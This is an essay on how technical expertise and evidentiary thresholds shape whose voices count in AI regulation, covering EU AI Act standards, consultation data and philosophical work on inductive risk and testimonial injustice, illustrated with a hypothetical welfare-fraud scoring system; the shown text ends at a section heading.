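# Technical expertise and the weight of civil society voices in AI regulation

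## Who writes AI rules and how the public can comment

AI regulation consists of the laws, standards and official guidance that govern how companies and public agencies build and use artificial intelligence. Legislatures pass the laws, but officials and technical committees write most of the detail. They usually invite public comments before they finish a text. Companies, universities, individuals and civil society organisations (non-commercial bodies such as rights groups, trade unions and consumer associations) may respond. Rule-writers often give more weight to a response that cites technical evidence and proposes regulatory wording than to one that does neither.

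Suppose a regulator publishes a draft rule on the accuracy of software that welfare agencies use to flag suspicious benefit claims. Two people send comments. One is a claimant whose agency stopped her payments after the software marked her as a likely fraudster. It took her five months to get the decision reversed. The other is an engineer at a company that sells such software. He has test results for several versions and knows how much the error rate changes when the population changes.

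The two people are invented, but EU institutions have raised the same concern. In its *AI Act* overview, the European Commission justifies the EU's general law on AI partly by the difficulty of finding out whether a system has unfairly disadvantaged someone who applied for a public benefit. In a recital to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, legislators wrote that biased eligibility or risk-scoring tools can keep certain groups from public services.

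An engineer and a benefits claimant who comment on a draft European standard would both use the same form. The usual template has columns for the clause number, the type of comment (general, technical or editorial), the justification and the proposed new wording. The engineer can fill in every column, but the claimant can write a long justification and perhaps nothing else, because the draft has no clause covering her complaint that nobody at the agency looked at her file before her payments stopped.

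Consultations that ask questions can be just as hard for members of the public as those that ask for comments on clauses. In autumn 2025 the European Commission consulted on draft guidance for reporting serious AI incidents. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), the Commission invited feedback and examples on how the proposed measures would interact with other reporting regimes. A compliance lawyer can answer that, but a person affected by an incident probably doesn't know which regimes exist.

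### What a submission can contain

A submission may contain technical facts, experiential knowledge and value inputs, often within one paragraph. Technical facts come from measurement or analysis, for example that the benefits software makes more errors on claims from regions missing from its training data. Experiential knowledge is also factual, but it comes from living or working with a system. The claimant knows that the letter gave no reason, that the helpline staff could not see her score, and that her caseworker treated the flag as a decision. These claims about how the system behaves in use can be true or false, and the vendor's test data do not cover them. A value input is a claim about what should be protected, how much risk is acceptable, or who should bear it, for example that payments should continue until a person has checked the file.

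A hypothetical example shows how these issues combine in a single requirement. An agency screens 100,000 claims, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. The software catches 90 percent of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 5 percent of the honest ones. It therefore flags 900 fraudsters and 4,950 honest claimants, so about 85 percent of the people it flags did nothing wrong. If the vendor raised the cut-off score, the software might catch only 600 fraudsters but wrongly flag only 990 people.

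The engineer can supply these counts, but the claimant knows better how a flag affects an honest person, which could mean one extra phone call or two months without rent money. Whether sparing 3,960 honest people justifies missing 300 more fraudsters is a value judgment. Whoever writes a minimum detection rate into a draft rule makes that judgment, even if no one ever raised the question.

A comment's source does not determine whether it offers a fact or a value judgment. An engineer who writes that an extra test would be "disproportionate" is making a value judgment, even if the language around it is technical. A claimants' union that counts wrongful flags among its members is supplying something close to a technical fact. Officials can check facts against other evidence, whoever supplies them, but they cannot check value judgments that way. How far technical expertise bears on value judgments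 is a separate question.

### The bodies that write the rules

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes EU laws, which the European Parliament and the member states' governments then amend and adopt. The AI Act, adopted this way in 2024, binds companies directly. The Commission's AI Office enforces the part of the act that covers general-purpose models, the kind that underlie chatbots. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Office has had the power since 2 August 2026 to demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, require corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

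The Commission also publishes guidelines on how it interprets the Act, and it says the AI Office draws up codes of practice in cooperation with leading AI developers. Companies sign these codes voluntarily. The first list of signatories to the code on AI-generated content has more than 180 organisations, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Neither the guidelines nor the code for general-purpose models is legally binding, as the law blog Technology's Legal Edge noted in *Latest wave of obligations under the EU AI Act take effect* (2025). But the AI Office, which helps write them, can also issue fines, so companies have good reason to read them closely.

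CEN and CENELEC, the European committees for general and for electrotechnical standardisation, are private associations of national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and, still, BSI in the United Kingdom. They write technical standards, which companies buy and choose whether to follow. In June 2021 they set up a joint committee, JTC 21, to draft the AI standards. A standard carries much more weight when the Commission has requested it to support a law. Outsiders can comment on a draft at one fixed stage, the public enquiry, through their national standards body.

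The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce, is the main author of AI guidance in the United States, but it has no general power to regulate companies. Its best-known AI text is the AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023, a voluntary guide to finding and managing the risks of AI systems. NIST wrote it through successive drafts, workshops and calls for comment. Only others can make the framework binding, for instance a customer who writes it into a contract or a state legislature that refers to it in a statute.

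The UK government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology runs much of the country's consultation on AI policy. It publishes a paper with questions, collects answers for some weeks and later publishes a response. That response is a statement of policy, and it changes legal duties only if ministers legislate or a regulator acts on it. The department's 2023 white paper on AI regulation, for example, set out principles and left existing regulators to apply them in their own sectors.

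AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models and study how to measure their dangers. The UK founded the first in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The American counterpart is part of NIST and was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. The institutes' test methods and findings are not legally binding. Outsiders work with them mostly as contractors, grant-holders or research partners, although the American institute has also asked for public comment on draft guidance. The institutes influence rules indirectly, because their choice of what to measure can shape the evidence that other bodies cite.

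### How a committee's text gains legal force

Since 1985, much EU product law has stated essential requirements in general terms and left the technical detail to harmonised standards. A harmonised standard is a European standard that a recognised standards body writes at the Commission's request to support an EU law, and that the Commission then cites in the EU's Official Journal. The AI Act needs such detail. It requires high-risk AI systems, including those that public authorities use to grant, reduce or withdraw essential benefits, to reach an "appropriate level of accuracy". The Act gives no figure or test for "appropriate", but a standard can supply both.

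Once the Commission has cited the standard, products that follow it get a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must presume that they meet the requirements the standard covers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards says this "shifts the regulatory burden of proof on public authorities to disprove conformity". A company may show compliance by other means, but then it has to make the case itself. The presumption holds only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements or obligations", according to the provision that creates it, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40*.

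The claimant's case shows what is at stake. Suppose the accuracy standard tells vendors to measure the overall error rate and leaves out errors within particular groups. A vendor that follows it has the presumption on accuracy, and an authority that suspects the software of flagging single parents twice as often must assemble the proof. One added line on group error rates, at the drafting stage, would put that work on the vendor. (The presumption concerns the vendor's duties under the AI Act. The claimant keeps whatever rights she has against the agency under welfare, data protection and equality law.)

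EU legislators depend so much on these standards that they postponed the rules on high-risk systems partly because the standards were late. The Commission requested the high-risk standards in May 2023. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026, reports that CEN and CENELEC missed the first deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one of August 2025. Under the amending regulation of July 2026, the rules for uses such as recruitment and benefits now apply from December 2027. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) records that the first of the standards, EN 18286 on quality management for AI providers, gained its legal effect on 14 October 2026. The Commission has not yet requested any standard for general-purpose models, so a code of practice is used instead, without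 the presumption of conformity.

The EU's Court of Justice has held that harmonised standards form part of EU law, and in March 2024 it found an overriding public interest in disclosing them. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory wanted the same openness for the drafting, including the experts' affiliations and the minutes of their meetings. It complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The European Commission replied in February 2026 that a standard becomes part of EU law only once it is cited in the Official Journal. It argued that drafts, minutes and experts' contributions have no legal effect, and that disclosing them would harm the commercial interests of the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC.

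In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the European Ombudsman found no maladministration and concluded that the Commission reviews the substance of the standards before approving them. She still encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more transparency. The Commission's legal point may well be right, but it leaves outsiders with little more than the public enquiry while the wording can still change, because their right to read a standard is strongest after the wording is final.

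### Formal, practical and interpretive thresholds

An evidentiary threshold is the form or standard of proof, written or unwritten, that a submission must meet before it can change a decision. It can be formal, practical or interpretive, and the remedies differ by type.

A formal threshold is a rule that requires expertise. The AI Act provides for a scientific panel to advise the AI Office, and the Commission must choose its members for their scientific or technical expertise. The claimant therefore cannot sit on it, however good her point. JTC 21 has a looser formal threshold, since people join as experts by applying through a national standards body. The European Commission defends the heavy presence of industry there by saying that turning legal requirements into specifications takes "highly technical profiles and industry expertise". It adds that companies are the main users of the standards.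 That second argument is about having a stake, which people scored by high-risk systems also have.

Practical thresholds are the demands of time, money, jargon and access that can keep people from taking part even when no rule excludes them. Any stakeholder may comment during a public enquiry, but they have to know that it is open, find the draft and understand it. The draft of the first AI Act standard is for sale as a PDF from iTeh Standards, an authorised distributor (*prEN 18286*, 2026). Money is not always the obstacle, since BSI lists drafts and their comment periods on a public website. The committee's working papers are on a platform that requires a personal login, and even within the Commission only a limited number of officials have one.

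Organisations with paid staff struggle as well. The EU funds four bodies to represent consumers, workers, the environment and small firms in standardisation. The trade union confederation's grant averages €366,000 a year and covers all fields of standards, not just AI. According to a 2025 evaluation, which the European Commission summarised for the Ombudsman, the four bodies' main difficulties were the length and cost of the process, the governance of the standards bodies, and a lack of awareness and skills. Even so, CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) credits the consumer body ANEC with contributing to EN 18286 from the beginning. This is good evidence that ANEC had access to the process, but weaker evidence that it influenced the standard.

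Once a comment has arrived, officials discount whatever they cannot verify or assign to a category in their analysis. A personal account that answers none of the numbered questions may end up under "other". For European standards, the pressure to favour verifiable comments comes partly from the checklist that the Commission applies to finished texts. Requirements must leave no room for arbitrary choices, tests must be reproducible, and compliance must be objectively verifiable. Requirements should also concern the product's design and properties, not the company's competence or resources. The checklist does not apply to comments, but a committee whose standard has to pass it has good reason to prefer comments that already resemble testable requirements.

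AI is hard to standardise, even for engineers. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) lists random behaviour and dependence on data among the reasons.

The claimant's main point could meet the checklist if someone rewrote it as a testable requirement. "Someone should have looked at my file" might become a requirement that the software withhold any recommendation to stop payments until a caseworker has recorded a review, which a tester can verify. Her other point, that the agency had too few trained caseworkers to review anything, can't be rewritten this way because it concerns an organisation's resources. The checklist cannot be quite so strict in practice, since the first standard to pass is about how providers organise themselves, but that standard applies to the company that makes the software, not to the agency that stopped her payments.

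Some value judgments enter AI rules through definitions, where few outsiders would look for them. The European Commission considered using an existing international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, to meet the AI Act's quality management requirement, but rejected it because of "foundational differences" over the concept of risk. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) usually defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, while the AI Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm. Under the ISO definition, a benefits agency that meets its savings target while wrongly cutting off several hundred people may have managed its risks well. A claimant who disagreed would have needed to know that the definition of risk was the place to object.

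## What technical expertise can and cannot settle

A regulator that gets the facts wrong can hurt the people it set out to protect. For example, groups representing benefits claimants might believe that simple software makes fewer mistakes, and persuade a regulator to allow only software whose scores a caseworker can explain in a sentence. If the groups are wrong, agencies will flag more honest people than before. To find out whether they are right, someone has to run both kinds of software on the same claims and count the errors, however strongly the groups feel.

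### The case for thresholds, and the replies

That example illustrates the main argument for an evidentiary threshold, which is that researchers establish a claim by testing it, and a majority vote cannot make it true. *Democratizing AI Governance* (Ter-Minassian, 2025) takes this argument from the French physicist Étienne Klein as part of the case for expert leadership, which it presents alongside the case for public participation.

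Officials are also short of time. If a consultation draws 1,000 submissions and an official gives each one ten minutes, reading them takes about 167 hours, or more than four working weeks, before anyone has checked a claim. Someone can write "These systems are wrong half the time" in seconds, but a statistician may need several days to find out whether it is true. Ter-Minassian adds that public debate about AI suffers from both exaggerated threats and unrealistic promises, so officials should expect confident errors from all sides.

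It can also be unclear who is really behind a submission. A vendor can pay a consultancy to collect ten thousand identical letters from "concerned taxpayers", and a campaign group can do much the same with a web form. A mass response (a large number of similar or identical submissions, usually organised by a campaign) proves that somebody was able to organise it, but is a poor measure of what most people think. Asking for evidence makes the tactic less effective, because ten thousand copies of an argument contain no more evidence than one.

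A body that ignored these reasons would write bad rules. But they support something narrower than the thresholds that rule-writers tend to apply.

Shortage of time does justify a filter, but the quickest filters check form, such as whether a comment cites a study or names a clause, which is a poor guide to truth. Caudill (2020), in *Expertise in Political Contexts*, a law professor's account of the first Trump administration's conflicts with scientists, repeats the warning that pseudoscience can have the form of science without the substance. Its promoters produce fake experts and pick out the few papers that agree with them. Anyone with money can meet a formal threshold this way, and so can people without much money now that language models can turn a grievance or a sales pitch into clause-by-clause comments with references. Officials should then look harder at the substance, but doing so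 uses up most of the time that the filter saved.

The argument from urgency often proves less than it seems to. Ter-Minassian cites the COVID-19 lockdowns as a case where epidemiological expertise had to override public opinion. Epidemiologists could forecast how many people would die with schools open and with schools shut. But their training did not equip them to decide how many weeks of lost schooling a prevented death is worth, a judgment that governments made whether or not they said so.

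Access to data also matters. Suppose the benefits software wrongly stops payments to one claimant in a hundred, and a claimants' union asks 50 of its members about it. The chance that none of them has been affected is 0.99 to the power of 50, or about 60 percent, so the union will probably have nothing to report about a fault that hits 1,000 households in every 100,000. The agency could find the fault in its own records. A threshold that requires the union to document cases first gives the work to the party less able to do it.

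In *Judgment Under Siege* (2005), Sheila Jasanoff, who studies how governments use science, argues that governments seldom ask experts for facts from a single discipline. They ask experts to assess incomplete knowledge from several fields and give an opinion, which requires judgment. Yet accountability rules mostly cover the quality of the science or the bias of individual experts, and neglect the committees through which experts give advice. Thresholds for public comments have the same gap, since officials examine the claimant's evidence closely but usually no outsider examines how the committee weighed it.

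### How much evidence is enough

Data alone cannot settle how much evidence a regulator should require. The philosopher Richard Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that because scientists never verify a hypothesis completely, accepting one means deciding that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. Rudner wrote that we would want much more certainty before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk, a term Carl Hempel introduced.

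One natural reply is that scientists should report a probability and leave the decision to whoever is responsible for it. A fraud model looks well suited to this. Suppose it gives each claim a calibrated probability *p* of being fraudulent, meaning, for example, that about 70 of every 100 claims scored 0.7 are fraudulent. Let C_FP be the cost of a false accusation (a false positive) and C_FN the cost of a missed fraud (a false negative).

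If the agency flags a claim, it accuses an honest person with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_FP. If it lets the claim through, the expected cost is *p* × C_FN. Flagging costs less when

(1 − *p*) × C_FP < *p* × C_FN,

which, solved for *p*, gives

*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If both errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a false accusation is nine times as bad as a missed fraud, the threshold is 0.9.

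If 100 claims all score 0.7, about 70 are fraudulent and 30 are honest, but nobody knows which. An agency that counts both errors equally flags all of them and accuses about 30 honest people. An agency that counts a false accusation as nine times worse than a missed fraud flags none of them and misses about 70 frauds. The agencies agree on every fact, and an engineer who audited them would find no mistake at either. At this score, flagging is the right decision only if a false accusation counts less than about 2.3 times as much as a missed fraud (0.7 divided by 0.3). A better model would score more claims near 0 or 1, where the relative weight of the two errors matters less, but it could not determine what that weight should be.

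Engineers can estimate the probability *p* that a claim is fraudulent, test whether those estimates are calibrated, and count the errors at any threshold. The agency's accountants can estimate the average loss from a missed fraud, and claimants can describe what a wrongful flag did to them. None of them has special knowledge that determines how much prevented fraud would justify wrongly flagging one honest person.

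The formula can also be used in reverse, to work out how an agency's cut-off weighs the two kinds of error. In the earlier example of 100,000 claims, raising the cut-off spared 3,960 honest people and let 300 more frauds through. An agency that keeps the lower cut-off is therefore treating one missed fraud as at least 13 times as bad as one wrongful flag (3,960 ÷ 300 = 13.2). Officials might be able to defend that ratio, for instance if a flag leads only to a phone call, but once they state it, people can dispute it without knowing any statistics.

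The formula gives every wrongful accusation the same cost, although a month without payments is far worse for someone with no savings. It also adds harms up, so enough recovered money can outweigh any number of accusations. A claimant who says that no agency should ever stop payments without first hearing the person rejects this adding up, and no setting of the two costs, including a higher C_FP, expresses her view.

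### Value judgments inside the numbers

So far the division of labour between engineer and public seems to hold, because *p* looks like a plain fact. Rudner doubted that scientists could escape value judgments even by reporting probabilities. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.7 accepts the hypothesis that it is 0.7, and must again decide how sure is sure enough. This argument is too quick, because someone can find a claim 70 percent likely without accepting anything in a yes-or-no way. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, concedes that critics rightly attacked Rudner's argument, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments. Her argument relies on the form in which advisers have to communicate their results and on the difference between private and public decisions.

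Heather Douglas, another philosopher, looked at what scientists do before they have a result to report. Her example in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) is research on dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study in which they had dosed rats for two years and counted liver tumours. Pathologists re-read the same liver slides in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency and in 1990 at the request of the paper industry, and each reading produced different tumour counts. The seven pathologists in 1990 could not agree on how to classify the slides, so they voted and treated four votes out of seven as a consensus.

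Treating every borderline slide as harmless risks understating the danger to the public, while treating them all as cancerous risks burdening industry for nothing. Hiding the dose from the pathologists would normally keep their preferences between these risks from affecting the count, but the higher doses had visibly poisoned the livers, so the pathologists could infer the dose from the slides. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after the 1990 reading. Douglas also reports that countries that assumed a safe threshold dose set acceptable levels about 100 times higher than countries that did not, and that the same rat data could support either assumption.

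Fraud models also have borderline cases. Engineers train them on past cases that investigators labelled as fraud or as honest. Suppose a claimant reported a new job three weeks late. One investigator might call it fraud and another a mistake, and the model learns from whichever label is in the file. Its *p* is then the probability that past investigators would have called the claim fraudulent, and a policymaker who sees only "0.7" cannot tell how those investigators treated doubtful cases.

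Calibration can also hide a choice. Suppose a model gives 100 claims a fraud score of 0.7. Half come from single parents, and 60 percent of these are fraudulent, against 80 percent of the others. Overall, 70 percent are fraudulent, so the model passes a calibration test on all the claims together. An agency that flags all 100 will accuse 20 honest single parents but only 10 honest people from the other half. Engineers can easily test for this difference, but only if somebody has decided that family status matters.

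Douglas writes that wanting a claim to be true is no reason to believe it, and that values enter only when people weigh the consequences of being wrong. Values hardly matter where the chance of error is tiny or an error would affect nobody outside the research. Claimants therefore have a reason to ask how the engineers produced the error counts, but no right to change them.

The same reasoning applies to officials who decide whether a comment contains enough evidence. Suppose they think there is a 20 percent chance that agencies routinely stop payments before anyone has opened the file. One remedy is to require a log entry proving that a caseworker looked first. If leaving the fault in place would be nine times as bad as requiring a needless log, officials should act when the chance of a fault is above 1/(1 + 9), or 10 percent, so 20 percent is enough. Suppose instead that the remedy is to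 withdraw the software everywhere, and that a needless withdrawal would be as bad as leaving the fault in place. Then officials should act only if they are more than 50 percent sure the fault exists. A single standard of proof for all comments will be too strict for minor safeguards or too lax for drastic ones.

### Who counts as an expert

If regulators need expertise for some questions, they have to decide who has it. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), the Cardiff University sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans agreed with colleagues who had shown that people without degrees can know things that certified scientists miss. But they worried that nobody had said how far participation in technical decisions should extend, which they called the "problem of extension".

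Collins and Evans distinguish people with no expertise in a field from those with interactional expertise, who know enough to hold an interesting conversation with its practitioners, and those with contributory expertise, who know enough to add to the field. Technical credentials, meaning degrees, jobs, publications or committee experience taken as proof of competence, match these levels only loosely. After the Chernobyl accident, English hill farmers knew more than government scientists about some aspects of how sheep behave on contaminated land, and Collins and Evans count these farmers as experts. Collins and Evans also hold that scientists who speak outside their specialism have no more authority than other citizens.

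A welfare rights adviser who has handled several hundred appeals against automated decisions would have contributory expertise in how fraud flags work in practice. A professor of machine learning who has never dealt with a benefits office would not, but a committee that chose applicants by their CVs would probably pick the professor. When experts on one side do not understand the other side's specialist language, Collins and Evans suggest that someone who knows enough of both should represent them. Civil society organisations with technical staff can represent claimants in this way.

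People with a stake in a decision also have political rights, which Collins and Evans distinguish from rights based on expertise. Their diagram of decision-making has a technical half and a political half, and scientists appear in both, as specialists in one and as ordinary citizens in the other. On this view, the claimant can have a say without passing as an expert, and the engineer's expertise gives him no extra say in judging how bad a false accusation is. Collins and Evans later described the theory as a defence against both excessive reliance on science and unrestrained suspicion of experts.

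In her reply, *Breaking the Waves in Science Studies* (2003), Jasanoff argued that expertise depends on institutions as well as on skilled people, because institutions decide whose skills they recognise and use. She added that members of the public take part to challenge how governments have framed a question, and not merely to help answer it. An agency might treat its fraud software as an engineering problem of accuracy, while a claimant might ask why the agency scores people at all, or why it has no software to find people who are entitled to benefits but have never claimed them. A committee could recruit the best experts on accuracy, with and without degrees, and never discuss either of the claimant's questions.

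Brian Wynne, who did the research on the farmers, complained that Collins and Evans had misunderstood it. Wynne (2008) asks whether such disputes are about knowledge or about people's concerns and what the issue means to them. In *Technologies of Humility*, Jasanoff proposes that governments facing uncertainty examine framing, vulnerability, distribution and learning. For the benefits software, this might mean asking what problem it is meant to solve, whom an error would hurt most, who saves money and who bears the losses, and how the agency would find out it was wrong.

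Collins and Evans can reply that framing is a political question, on which everyone has standing. That works if the political discussion takes place before the experts start drafting. Someone who first sees a European standard at the public enquiry, when the clauses already exist, has missed that discussion. Jasanoff's criticism seems to apply more to how rule-writers use the distinction between technical and political questions than to the distinction itself.

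### Whose word officials believe

The claimant fits awkwardly into this scheme. Collins and Evans reserve "expertise" for specialist skills and do not count long experience alone. She has no specialist skill, but she can describe what happened to her. That makes her a witness, and officials have to decide whether to believe her.

In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker describes testimonial injustice, which occurs when a hearer gives a speaker less credibility than she deserves because of prejudice about the kind of person she is. Fricker's best-known example is Tom Robinson, the black defendant in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, whom a white jury refuses to believe. The jurors wrong him as someone who knows things, and they also miss the truth in his testimony.

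People accused of benefit fraud are especially likely to have their complaints doubted. An official who reads "I did nothing wrong" from someone with a fraud flag on her record may think the flag is a reason to doubt her, but it comes from the system she is complaining about.

Still, Fricker's concept does not cover every case in which officials ignore someone. An official who sets aside all personal accounts, from engineers as well as claimants, may be making a mistake, but he is not acting on prejudice. The claimant wrote that caseworkers treat the flag as a decision. If officials would have recorded the same comment from a vendor as useful operational experience, they had no good reason to file the claimant's version under "other". Elizabeth Anderson, a philosopher who extended Fricker's idea to institutions in 2012, pointed out that people judge credibility by markers such as education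 and standard grammar. Where access to education is unfair, relying on those markers can produce an unjust result even if the reader has no personal prejudice. Anderson's extension bears more directly on evidentiary thresholds than Fricker's original case, because a comment template rewards the same markers.

Defenders of thresholds can fairly reply that some testimony is false or mistaken and that officials cannot investigate every story. But the strength of a story as evidence depends on the claim. One credible account is decent evidence that an agency *can* stop payments without anyone opening the file, though very weak evidence of how often this happens. The account does give officials a reason to ask the agency for its records, which they can use to find out how often.

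### Aims for citizens, means for experts

The political philosopher Thomas Christiano proposed a division of labour in *The Rule of the Many* (1996). Citizens choose their society's aims, and politicians, officials and experts work out the means. Citizens do not need to understand the means to remain in charge. In the fraud example, the public or its representatives would decide that a false accusation is nine times worse than a missed fraud, and engineers would work out that the threshold should be 0.9. If this division holds, officials may demand technical evidence for claims about means, but not for claims about aims.

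But people object to means as well as aims. An engineer might find that adding claimants' nationality or neighbourhood makes the scores more accurate and report this as a better means to an agreed end, yet many people would call it wrong however well it worked. People also change their aims when they learn the consequences. Someone who was sure about a nine-to-one ratio may reconsider on hearing that 70 frauds out of 100 claims will go through.

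Jasanoff makes a more general objection with Hilton Simmet in *No Funeral Bells*, where they argue that the facts used in policy already carry norms. Somebody has chosen whose experience matters, and institutions have produced the facts by procedures that reflect public values. Facts also help settle which issues remain open to democratic debate, and people use them to imagine their collective future. In *The Physicist and The Sheep Farmer*, Waldman similarly concludes from two cases of nuclear contamination that expertise in political contexts is never "unmediated".

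All this is true of the benefits software, where investigators' labels already contain judgments about fraud. But the distinction can still be useful, because how many honest people a given cut-off will flag is a different question from how many are too many. Collins and Evans rightly criticise the habit of concluding that two things are really one because the boundary between them is unclear.

Citizens need to stay involved after they choose the aims, but experts cannot hand every value judgment back to the public, since no pathologist can hold a consultation about each borderline slide. Experts can, however, state which convention they followed and how the result would change under the opposite one. Rudner thought that scientific objectivity partly consists in being precise about the value judgments that people make in an inquiry. An engineer could report the number of wrongful flags twice,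 once with late reporting counted as fraud and once with it counted as a mistake. This takes little extra work, and the claimants' union could then see which judgment to argue about. Organisers of public deliberation can also design the process to separate value questions from technical ones.

### What officials may ask of a value input

Value inputs should face some threshold, even though they contain no evidence to check. Officials have good reason to ask whom a value input represents, whether it is consistent, and whether acting on it would violate anyone's rights.

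A group that claims to speak for benefits claimants should be able to say how it knows what they want, including how many members it has and whether it asked them. This applies only to submissions that claim to speak for others. An argument that the agency should hear people before it cuts off their income is no better or worse for having few supporters. A headcount can also miss the people who matter most. If 2 percent of the population claims a benefit, a representative poll of 1,000 people will include about 20 claimants. Cohen and Suzor, in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* (2024), point out that a majority may fail to recognise a threat to a common interest when a marginalised group experiences it differently.

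It is also fair to demand consistency. No cut-off can eliminate both wrongful flags and missed frauds at once while honest and fraudulent claims overlap in their scores, so officials can ask a group that demands automated screening with neither error which error it would accept. If a group gives nine times as much weight to a false accusation against a pensioner as to one against a migrant, it should explain why. The agency should meet the same standard, and not call wrongful flags a grave matter in its foreword while treating 13 of them as equal to one missed fraud in its software.

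Rights limit how officials may act on people's values, however widely those values are shared. Suppose a careful survey found that most people favour extra checks on foreign-born claimants. The finding would be representative, and the view might be consistent. Officials could hear the view, but equality law could still forbid the agency to act on it.

A person with no technical credentials can meet all of these conditions. Officials may find these conditions harder to apply to industry, which seldom has to show that its views on acceptable risk represent anyone else's.

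### Contesting decisions after consultation

The discussion so far assumes that officials put questions to the affected public, the people whose lives a system or rule changes. Cohen and Suzor, two Australian legal scholars, think this arrangement gives too much power to whoever asks the questions. They write mainly about AI companies, several of which have tried consulting the public. Anthropic, for example, recruited 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for its chatbot. But the organiser chooses the participants, the agenda and what happens to the results. In interviews that Cohen and Suzor cite, people who work in AI said that commercial labs tend to seek quick public input on narrow questions, not on what to build. A process that aims at a reasoned consensus may also hide whom it left out.

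They would keep consultation but also want people to be able to challenge decisions, and they list three conditions for this. People need the capacity to organise, because an individual rarely has the time or money to fight a system. Power must be divided, so that someone other than the decision-maker can respond to a challenge. And challengers need information that does not come only from the organisation they are challenging.

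Australia's "robodebt" scheme automatically calculated debts for people on benefits, often by spreading their yearly income evenly across fortnights in which they had earned quite different amounts. People complained to the department, campaigned on social media and brought class actions, while journalists, the Ombudsman, Senate committees and finally a Royal Commission investigated. Together they exposed the scheme as wrong and unlawful. Claimants with irregular jobs could check the department's figures against their own payslips, and none had to propose new wording for a clause.

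Robodebt's victims, however, could contest their treatment only after it had harmed them, and doing so took years. Contestation also has thresholds. Cohen and Suzor would let bodies use objective criteria to exclude people who act in bad faith. Courts require a legal ground for the claim and proof of who caused the harm, which in cases about AI may be harder to supply than a technical comment. Courts also need legal limits to enforce, as Cohen and Suzor acknowledge. If no rule requires a person to review the file before payments stop, a claimant may have no grounds to sue and would have to ask the people who draft the rules to add that requirement.

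## How the European Commission sorts written responses on the AI Act

The European Commission has asked for written comments on its AI rules several times since 2020, and its questions have become narrower. In 2020 it had not yet proposed a law, so it could ask what worried people about AI and how strictly to regulate it. By late 2024 the AI Act was in force, and the Commission mostly wanted to know which phrases in it needed explaining. The benefits claimant could have answered the 2020 questions without help, but probably not the 2024 ones.

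### Who answers

The European Commission's first consultation, on the White Paper of February 2020 that set out its early ideas, stayed open for almost 17 weeks. The online survey had sections on support for AI, options for regulation, and safety and liability. In *Public consultation results on the White Paper on AI* (2020), the electronics industry association AENEAS reported more than 1,250 replies. The Commission counted 1,215 contributions in the memorandum attached to its 2021 proposal. Individuals sent 406 of them, companies and business associations 352, and civil society organisations 160.

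The Commission published its proposal for the Act in April 2021 and received 304 comments by the 6 August deadline. It set no questions, so people could write what they liked, but they were now responding to a legal text of 85 articles. By then the Parliament and the member states' governments controlled the text, and the Commission's role was to pass them the feedback.

Two later consultations informed guidelines on how to interpret the finished Act. The 2024 figures below come from *Analysis of EU AI Office stakeholder consultations* (2025), which the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, wrote under contract to the Commission. The 2025 figures come from the Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), its first annual review of which AI uses the Act bans or treats as high-risk.

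| Consultation | Time open | Responses | Business | Civil society organisations | Answering as individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White Paper, 2020 | 17 weeks | 1,215 | 29% | 13% | 33% |
| AI definition and prohibited practices, 2024 | 4 weeks | 383 | 47% | 14% | under 20% |
| High-risk systems, 2025 | 6 weeks | 547 | 27% companies, 17% associations | 10%, plus 1% consumer groups | 25% |

The categories changed between consultations, so small differences mean little, and some of the 2025 associations may not represent business. The last column also combines different kinds of respondents. In 2024, only 22 respondents described themselves as citizens, fewer than the 25 who answered from the United States. Of the 138 people who answered for themselves in 2025, 47 were providers or deployers of AI systems and 63 were academics or independent experts. The Commission lists no 2025 group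 for citizens or for people affected by an AI system, so any who answered are probably among the 14 who chose "other".

Who responds depends partly on who hears about a consultation. The 2024 questionnaire was open to the general public, but the European Commission's announcement named AI providers, businesses, national authorities, academia, research institutions and civil society. The trade union confederation ETUC reports such consultations in a newsletter read by people who already follow AI standards. Belgium, where many European associations have their offices, supplied 58 of the 383 responses in 2024. No responses came from Bulgaria, Cyprus, Latvia, Lithuania or Malta.

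CEPS warned that industry and technical respondents dominated the answers, so the results might not reflect what matters to the people AI affects most. In an opinion piece, *Regulating AI without the people*, Alrawi (2025) goes further and calls the Act's consultation phases largely inaccessible to ordinary citizens and non-profit groups. The numbers support his claim about citizens, but he overstates the case for non-profit groups, since about 54 civil society organisations answered in 2024, including Access Now and the consumer federation BEUC.

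### Fitting a complaint into the form

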